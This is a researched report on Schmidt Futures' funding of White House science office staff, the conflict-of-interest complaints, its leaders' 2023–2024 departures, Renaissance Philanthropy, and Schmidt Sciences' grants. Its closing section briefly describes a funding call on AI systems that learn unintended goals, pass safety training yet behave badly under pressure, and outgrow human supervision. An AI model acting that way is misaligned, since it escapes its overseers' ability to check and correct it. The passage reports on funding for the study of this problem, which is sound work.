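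Aidinoff became an FAS fellow anyway. The fellowship ended after six weeks, when he became OSTP's acting chief of staff, according to a letter to the office from the Republican senator Charles Grassley (2023). The Daily Beast's *Whistleblower Alleges Former Google CEO Has Unprecedented Sway Over White House Science* obscured this sequence by listing "Chief of Staff Marc Aidinoff" among the people whose pay Schmidt had funded, which sounds as if a private donor was paying him while he ran the office day to day. Even by Grassley's hostile account, the outside money stopped when Aidinoff took that job.

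An OSTP spokesperson told Thompson that Ho had been in her assignment for only a week, and that Aidinoff had himself raised ethics concerns because she described the money to him as coming from Schmidt Futures. Ho's inexperience in the role might explain her loose wording, but it doesn't explain why Koizumi contacted Kalil. If donors had no part in placements, Koizumi had little reason to approach an executive at one of them. But Kalil was also an OSTP consultant at the time, so Koizumi may just have been asking a colleague for help. Nobody could tell in which capacity Kalil was acting, which is the problem with dual roles that Wallace had identified.

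### The case against Schmidt Futures

Wallace later told Politico that she and other OSTP lawyers had noticed "a large number of staff with financial connections to Schmidt Futures". The House Republican Conference's *Biden's Science Office Indirectly Funded by Big Tech Foundation* (2022) quotes Politico's count of more than a dozen "associates" of Schmidt in an office of 140, or about one person in ten. The term covered current and former employees of Schmidt, among others, and Politico identified only two OSTP staff whose salaries his money had indirectly paid.

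Schmidt's most valuable connection was probably with Eric Lander, who ran OSTP until February 2022. Schmidt knew him well enough to get a hearing without the help of a fellow on a temporary contract. Since 2012, Schmidt had been on the board of the Broad Institute, the genomics centre that Lander led before he joined the government. Weeks after Biden nominated Lander, the institute announced a $150 million gift from Schmidt, which it said had been in preparation since early 2020. Schmidt then became chair of its board.

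In March 2022 Wallace filed a whistleblower complaint. According to the complaint and press accounts that Blevins and Roan summarised, OSTP's lawyers had flagged potential conflicts involving Schmidt Futures over the course of a year, and Lander had bullied them for it. Lander had already resigned, after a White House investigation found credible evidence that he mistreated staff. News coverage at the time attributed his departure to his conduct at work, so his resignation isn't evidence of wrongdoing over Schmidt. Wallace stayed on and was still listed as deputy general counsel and chief operating officer in October 2023 (OSTP, 2023). Her August 2021 email deserves more weight than anything she said later, because she wrote it as the office's lawyer, months before the dispute became public.

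The Tech Transparency Project counted at least 24 FAS fellows in federal agencies and compared their postings with Schmidt's investments. At least six worked on clean energy at the Department of Energy, and Schmidt had invested in several clean energy companies. Another worked on immigration and AI at US Citizenship and Immigration Services, where Rebellion Defense, an AI contractor that Schmidt had backed, appeared to have contracts. Grassley made the same argument about AI, naming Schmidt's stakes in Google, Rebellion Defense, Abacus.AI and SandboxAQ. He argued that the "sound public purpose" the IPA requires could not include serving corporations or their shareholders.

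Overlaps like these are weak evidence. Schmidt has invested in so many fields that almost any technologist the government hired would work in an area related to one of his companies. The Tech Transparency Project did not identify a contract, grant or rule that a fellow had influenced in favour of one of them. It also described Convergent Research as a vehicle for investing in bioengineering start-ups, although the organisations Convergent launches are nonprofits that pay donors no return.

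Two of its other findings are harder to dismiss. One FAS fellow was an associate product manager at Schmidt Futures while posted to the General Services Administration. The posting may have been an ordinary rotation in the associate product manager program. But it placed a Schmidt Futures employee in a federal agency through a nonprofit, when the company could not legally have sponsored the posting itself. FAS removed the fellow's name from its public list within days of Politico's first story.

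Schmidt Futures also paid for a Day One Project initiative on how the Department of Defense makes its budget. The planned results included lists of candidates for a federal commission on the subject and for the commission's staff, though officials still made the appointments.

In *Playing Both Sides*, a commentary for the privacy group EPIC, Winters (2022) saw the OSTP ties as adding to Schmidt's already large influence on AI policy. Schmidt had openly chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. This role weakens the idea that he needed a hidden route into government. It also lends some support to the Tech Transparency Project's worry that officials would hear similar advice from several bodies with the same funder and mistake it for a consensus.

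### The replies

Schmidt Futures answered that pooled philanthropic money had helped staff federal agencies for over 25 years, and that the 1976 law that created OSTP urges the director to use the services and personnel of private organisations. It also said that a neutral party distributed the Talent Hub's money and that Schmidt Futures had no control over appointments, policies or the choice of agencies. FAS said that a firewall separated its donors from its placements. The White House said the relationship was not unusual, and OSTP told Thompson that its lawyers review each newcomer's potential conflicts and order recusals where necessary.

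Private donors played a smaller part in this tradition than that suggests. In February 2020, under Donald Trump, OSTP had 71 staff. Of these, 34 were on loan from other federal agencies, only four had come under the IPA and five were fellows, according to figures Blevins and Roan obtained. By July 2023, OSTP had not published a similar breakdown for the Biden years, so outsiders could not check whether privately paid staff had become more common.

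The legal defence is stronger. Federal rules bar a company from sponsoring an IPA assignee, but they don't clearly cover a company that donates to a nonprofit sponsor. Blevins and Roan listed this among the points Congress might want to examine. Schmidt Futures may well have followed the law as written, in which case the complaint is about a gap in the law.

OSTP's point about legal review is also partly right, because Wallace spotted a conflict and objected in writing, as an ethics lawyer should. But Aidinoff still arrived as an FAS fellow, and it isn't clear whether OSTP first removed Kalil from the process.

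It is reasonable to call Kalil's dual role a conflict of interest, as OSTP's own lawyer did at the time. The payments to fellows look less serious, because FAS and the agencies acted as intermediaries between donors and officials and Schmidt Futures provided only a limited share of the money. The payments would look worse if donors could choose whom their money supported, which Ho's email suggests but does not prove.

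Schmidt Futures complained that Politico had offered no example of its staff making policy through OSTP, and neither the Tech Transparency Project nor Grassley later named a policy that OSTP had changed for Schmidt's benefit. That doesn't prove OSTP made no such change, since private advice leaves few traces and OSTP was slow to release records.

The focused research organization is the clearest case of an idea supported by Schmidt Futures reaching federal policy, since NSF's X-Labs program resembles it. But NSF announced that program under a different president, and Schmidt has no obvious way to profit from it.

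### Grassley's inquiry and the IPA rules

Grassley wrote to ten agencies on 10 January 2023. He asked OSTP to provide, by 24 January, a list of all its IPA assignees, the agreements behind their appointments, and every record that mentioned FAS, Eric Schmidt or Schmidt Futures. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) reports that OSTP had not supplied the material by 6 February. No published findings from the inquiry are known.

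OSTP's ethics checks remained patchy. The Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2025) records that only four of eight special government employees received their initial ethics training in 2024. Inspectors also found two newcomers with financial conflicts of interest that OSTP should have dealt with. They did not connect either problem with Schmidt Futures, which the Schmidts were by then folding into other organisations.

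The IPA guidance did change, but for a different reason. In January 2022, two months before Politico's first story, GAO, the audit office of Congress, reported that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) did not know how often agencies used the program. GAO also wanted clearer limits on assignees acting as managers. At the time, the guidance said that assignees "may exercise supervision over federal employees", as FedManager's *GAO Report Highlights Need for Comprehensive OPM Guidance to Address Staffing Shortages* noted. OPM agreed to revise the guidance, according to Federal Times' *Why aren't more agencies using the personnel mobility program* (2022).

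By July 2023 the guidance allowed assignees to lead projects and assign work, but not to rate, reward or discipline federal employees. It still did not specifically address policymaking. Blevins and Roan suggested that Congress could pay for more permanent staff or bar assignees from policymaking at OSTP, though a ban would risk losing expertise. They noted that borrowing more people from federal agencies would reduce the role of private money, but that those people might favour their home agencies.

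## Why did the leaders leave in 2023 and 2024, and what did they do next?

Eric Braverman and Tom Kalil each left Schmidt Futures to start a nonprofit with initial funding from the Schmidts. Neither they nor the Schmidts announced any other reason. The Schmidts were moving their science programs into a separate organisation in the same months, which probably affected the timing of at least Braverman's exit.

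### The sequence

On 15 August 2023 Schmidt Futures told its staff that Braverman was leaving as chief executive. He planned to start a public charity called Telescope with seed money from the Schmidts, according to Axios' *First look*. Elizabeth Young McNally, who ran the talent ventures, and Stuart Feldman, the chief scientist, took over as co-chief executives.

The Schmidts praised Braverman's "energy in building Schmidt Futures" and said they would support his early projects "while we continue our own work". Braverman thanked them for their generosity. Departing executives usually get a warm statement even when the parting is unfriendly, so the praise is weak evidence of goodwill. The promise of money is better evidence, though the Schmidts did not say how much they would give.

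Seven weeks later, on 3 October, the couple published a two-sentence notice, Schmidt Futures' *An Update From our Founders* (2023). They promised "more focused teams and organizations" and further news in the coming weeks and months, but did not name Braverman or any other person or program.

The main new organisation was Schmidt Sciences, which the Schmidts launched in January 2024 with Feldman as president and chief scientist. It said it had evolved from "the core science work" of Schmidt Futures. It would cover AI and computing, astrophysics, biosciences and climate, along with programs that span the sciences.

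Schmidt Sciences also differs legally from the old Schmidt Futures. According to its *FAQs*, it is an LLC with charitable status and a subsidiary of the Schmidts' private foundation. So for this part of their giving, the couple gave up some of the freedoms they had when a for-profit company operated Schmidt Futures.

Kalil left in May 2024. On 6 May he announced Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit that helps wealthy people and foundations design and run science programs. The Schmidts made the founding donation, but Kalil would not disclose its size, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Can Fund a Tech Revolution* (2024).

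### What may explain the departures

The day after the news about Braverman, Semafor reported that Eric Schmidt was building a nonprofit to tackle scientific problems with AI. Schmidt had already hired Sam Rodriques, who co-wrote the blueprint for focused research organizations (FROs), and Andrew White, a University of Rochester professor who applied AI to chemistry. Most of the money would come from Schmidt's own fortune. The nonprofit would pay for competitive salaries and computing power that academics struggle to get. Semafor's anonymous sources warned that the plans could change, but the project went ahead as FutureHouse.

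By the summer of 2023, Schmidt was putting new money into AI for science. Braverman's best-known programs searched for talented people in every field, and a founder who wants a science organisation has good reason to put a scientist in charge. A change in the founders' priorities is therefore a plausible explanation for Braverman's exit, but the evidence is circumstantial. Semafor did not mention Braverman, and he may instead have decided to leave for his own reasons and so given the Schmidts an occasion to reorganise.

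This explanation fits Kalil less well, because science was his field. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also reported that he stayed involved with Convergent Research and FutureHouse after he left. The Schmidts chose Feldman to run their new science organisation, but it isn't clear whether Kalil wanted the job.

Kalil said that a 2018 report by the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy for nonprofits, had helped prompt his move. The report found that the nearly 2,000 American individuals and families worth more than $500 million gave away an average of just 1.2% of their assets. After seven years of helping one couple give money away, Kalil could reasonably have concluded that he would achieve more by persuading other wealthy people to give.

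None of the announcements mentions the dispute over the White House science office. Politico published its first story about the dispute 17 months before Braverman left and more than two years before Kalil did. The departures could still be connected to the dispute, but nothing in the public statements supports that.

### Where the senior staff went

Braverman told Axios that he would announce "some exciting new plans with Telescope" within weeks. No later announcement, grant or program from Telescope has been found, nor any later job for Braverman. The charity may have changed its name or worked without publicity, so this doesn't show that it failed. Tax filings would be the best place to check, because American public charities normally have to file a return every year. Public charities also generally need support from more than one family, so Braverman would have had to find other donors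 once the Schmidts' seed money ran out.

In July 2024, an Evidence Action biography still listed McNally as co-chief executive of Schmidt Futures, six months after Feldman had become president of Schmidt Sciences. It is unclear what McNally did afterwards.

Kumar Garg, who had run the Technology and Society portfolio, went with Kalil and became president of Renaissance, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How a New Philanthropy Advisory Firm Aims to Drive Science and Tech*.

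Feldman appears still to lead Schmidt Sciences in late 2026; his staff page, Schmidt Sciences' *Stuart Feldman*, lists him as president. Programmers know him best for writing Make, a tool that builds software from its source files. In January 2026 he presented the organisation's plan for a space telescope larger than Hubble and three observatories on the ground. Some astronomers worried that so much private money would give governments an excuse to cut their own spending. In Scientific American's *The First-Ever Private Space Telescope Could Launch before Decade’s End*, Feldman replied that "we're not replacing NSF or NASA" and that Schmidt Sciences was filling gaps those agencies were not designed to fill.

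### Where the programs went

The science programs mostly followed Feldman to Schmidt Sciences. AI2050 moved there with James Manyika still co-chair and Mark Greaves as executive director, according to Penn Engineering's *Schmidt Sciences to Award $12 Million to Advance Research on Beneficial AI*. AI2050's awards grew from $12 million in December 2024 to $18 million in November 2025, and it named another 28 fellows in October 2026.

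Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* shows that other research continued too. Schmidt Sciences still selects Schmidt Science Fellows, who are young researchers changing discipline, and Polymaths, who are professors moving into new fields. In September 2026 it committed up to $2.5 million to each of eight Polymaths. In July 2026 it reported on a five-year climate modelling effort, which must have begun before Schmidt Sciences existed and was probably the one Feldman had overseen at Schmidt Futures. The Virtual Institute for Scientific Software also continued, and now offers its engineers to some of the AI researchers Schmidt Sciences funds.

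The talent programs are harder to trace. The Quad Fellowship had moved to the Institute of International Education by January 2024. It is uncertain who runs Rise now and where the International Strategy Forum went. In April 2024, Schmidt Futures wrote in *Our Perspectives* that some of its programs and grantees now belonged to Schmidt Sciences, but did not list which had moved, stayed or closed.

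### How Renaissance Philanthropy works

Kalil needed the backing of only one couple at Schmidt Futures, but at Renaissance he has to find donors for each program. He told Hear This Idea that the main lesson about the very rich is that "if you've met one philanthropist, you've met one philanthropist". Many wealthy people are still running companies and plan to think about giving when they retire. Some have watched the press attack active donors and would rather stay out of it. Few want to do what Bill Gates did when he left his job as chief executive and built a foundation with a staff of 2,000.

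Renaissance offers donors expertise without a permanent staff. Its main product is a fund with an end date and a "thesis", meaning a claim about what would move a whole field forward. An expert in the field runs the fund and decides which researchers to back. Kalil looks for experts who can explain what is holding their field back, because most scientists who meet a donor ask for money for their own laboratory.

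One of these funds, ARC, deals with catastrophic climate risks. Joshua Elliott, Renaissance's chief scientist, believed funders were neglecting emergencies such as the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They were paying scientists to model how the ice might collapse and how far the sea would rise, but not to find out whether engineers could do anything about it. Elliott asked researchers for their best ideas while looking for donors to share the cost. The founding partners include the Bernard and Anne Spitzer Charitable Trust, the Navigation Fund and Outlier Projects, according to Renaissance Philanthropy. ARC funded its first projects in 2024, and Garg planned to add more the following year.

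The donors could support a specialised field without hiring a climate scientist, and the researchers could apply to one fund instead of approaching several rich families. But everyone depends heavily on the intermediary's judgment. Elliott was already convinced that climate engineering deserved more money, and the researchers he consulted stood to receive it. The fund's end date is a partial safeguard, because donors have to be persuaded again before they pay for a second round.

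Having many donors protects Renaissance from what happened at Schmidt Futures, where one couple could decide to reorganise the whole organisation. It also means that an important idea gets no funding if no donor likes it. Kalil noted that donors who made their money in technology often ask how they would know whether a project had succeeded. The question is fair, but it favours research with a measurable goal over research whose value is hard to predict.

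Funds can also begin with the expert alone. In September 2026, Jennifer Doleac, who writes a newsletter on law, economics and crime, announced in *What's next* (Doleac, 2026) that she was building a fund at Renaissance to reduce crime and violence.

### Renaissance's totals and its AI funds

Renaissance reported $214 million for its first year. By May 2026, after two years, the total was $533 million, according to Renaissance Philanthropy (2026). Of this, $268 million was for its own 22 programs and funds, about $12 million each on average, and the other $265 million was money it had "unlocked" for other organisations.

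The $268 million is the firmer half of the $533 million total. For the other half, a donor who gives to a university after talking to Kalil might have given anyway, and Renaissance did not explain how it decides which gifts to count. Both halves measure money raised, not what the research has achieved. Still, $268 million in two years is a lot for a new organisation, and it shows that donors besides the Schmidts find the model attractive. Even the full $533 million is tiny compared with Kalil's ambition, at about 0.003% of the $20 trillion that Renaissance estimates the world's billionaires hold.

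Several of the funds involve AI. The AI for Math Fund pays for open-source tools, datasets and other shared infrastructure that universities and companies tend to neglect, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *2025 Annual Report*. The AI and Education Program set out to double how fast students learn subjects such as middle school math. A newer program, LEVI Literacy, aims to use AI tools that schools can afford to halve the number of struggling readers. It gives developers several years of funding and technical help, and the Walton Family Foundation is an anchor funder of the wider LEVI effort, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's announcement. The organisation has yet to publish evidence that it has met these targets.

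Renaissance also works with governments. Kalil told Hear This Idea that Renaissance would help bring private money into the programs of ARIA, the British research agency, and help scientists prepare for jobs at similar agencies. This resembles his work at Schmidt Futures, but with money and partners from many more places.

### Schmidt Sciences' AI safety program

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences launched AI Safety Science, a $10 million program led by Michael Belinsky, a director in its AI institute. Belinsky had advised foundations at Bridgespan and designed India's first development impact bond, in which investors earn a return if a social program works, according to SCAI's *Michael Belinsky* (2025). By July the program had awarded slightly more than $10 million to 27 projects, an average of roughly $370,000.

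That month Schmidt Sciences also joined the Alignment Project, an international effort led by Britain's AI Security Institute to fund research on keeping AI systems under control. Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter, whose research Schmidt Sciences already supported, joined the project's advisory board.

The program is now named the Science of Trustworthy AI. Its 2026 call for proposals, from Schmidt Sciences, sets out three aims:

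- Explain and predict misalignment, when a system learns goals its developers did not intend. Models can pass safety training and still behave badly in unfamiliar situations, under pressure or over long conversations.
- Develop tests that measure what they claim to measure and that predict how a system will behave in use, along with methods that change what a system learns and not just what it says.
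- Find ways to supervise AI systems whose work is too advanced for people to check directly, and to manage the risks when many systems interact.

Applicants could request up to $1 million or, in a larger tier, $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years. Schmidt Sciences preferred ambitious proposals in the larger tier. It also offered computing power and credits for the leading companies' models, which academic teams often cannot afford to experiment on. It warned against proposing new benchmarks without a good argument that the scores would be meaningful.

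Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* justifies the spending by arguing that companies have weaker incentives to fund basic safety research than to improve their products, especially when the benefits are distant or widely shared. This is a good argument for philanthropy, but companies also contribute to the work. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, Google DeepMind is a partner, with Schmidt Sciences and ARIA, in a separate $10 million fund on the risks of interacting AI agents. Google.org also supports the fund. Companies bring expertise and access along with their money, but researchers may find it harder to criticise a company that helps pay them.

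The program's current size is uncertain. Schmidt Sciences planned to notify applicants in the summer of 2026, but its news list through October shows no safety awards from that round. Two $5 million grants would equal the original program's total funding. But safety has been a modest part of Schmidt Sciences' spending. In October 2025, for example, it awarded $45 million for carbon cycle research alone.
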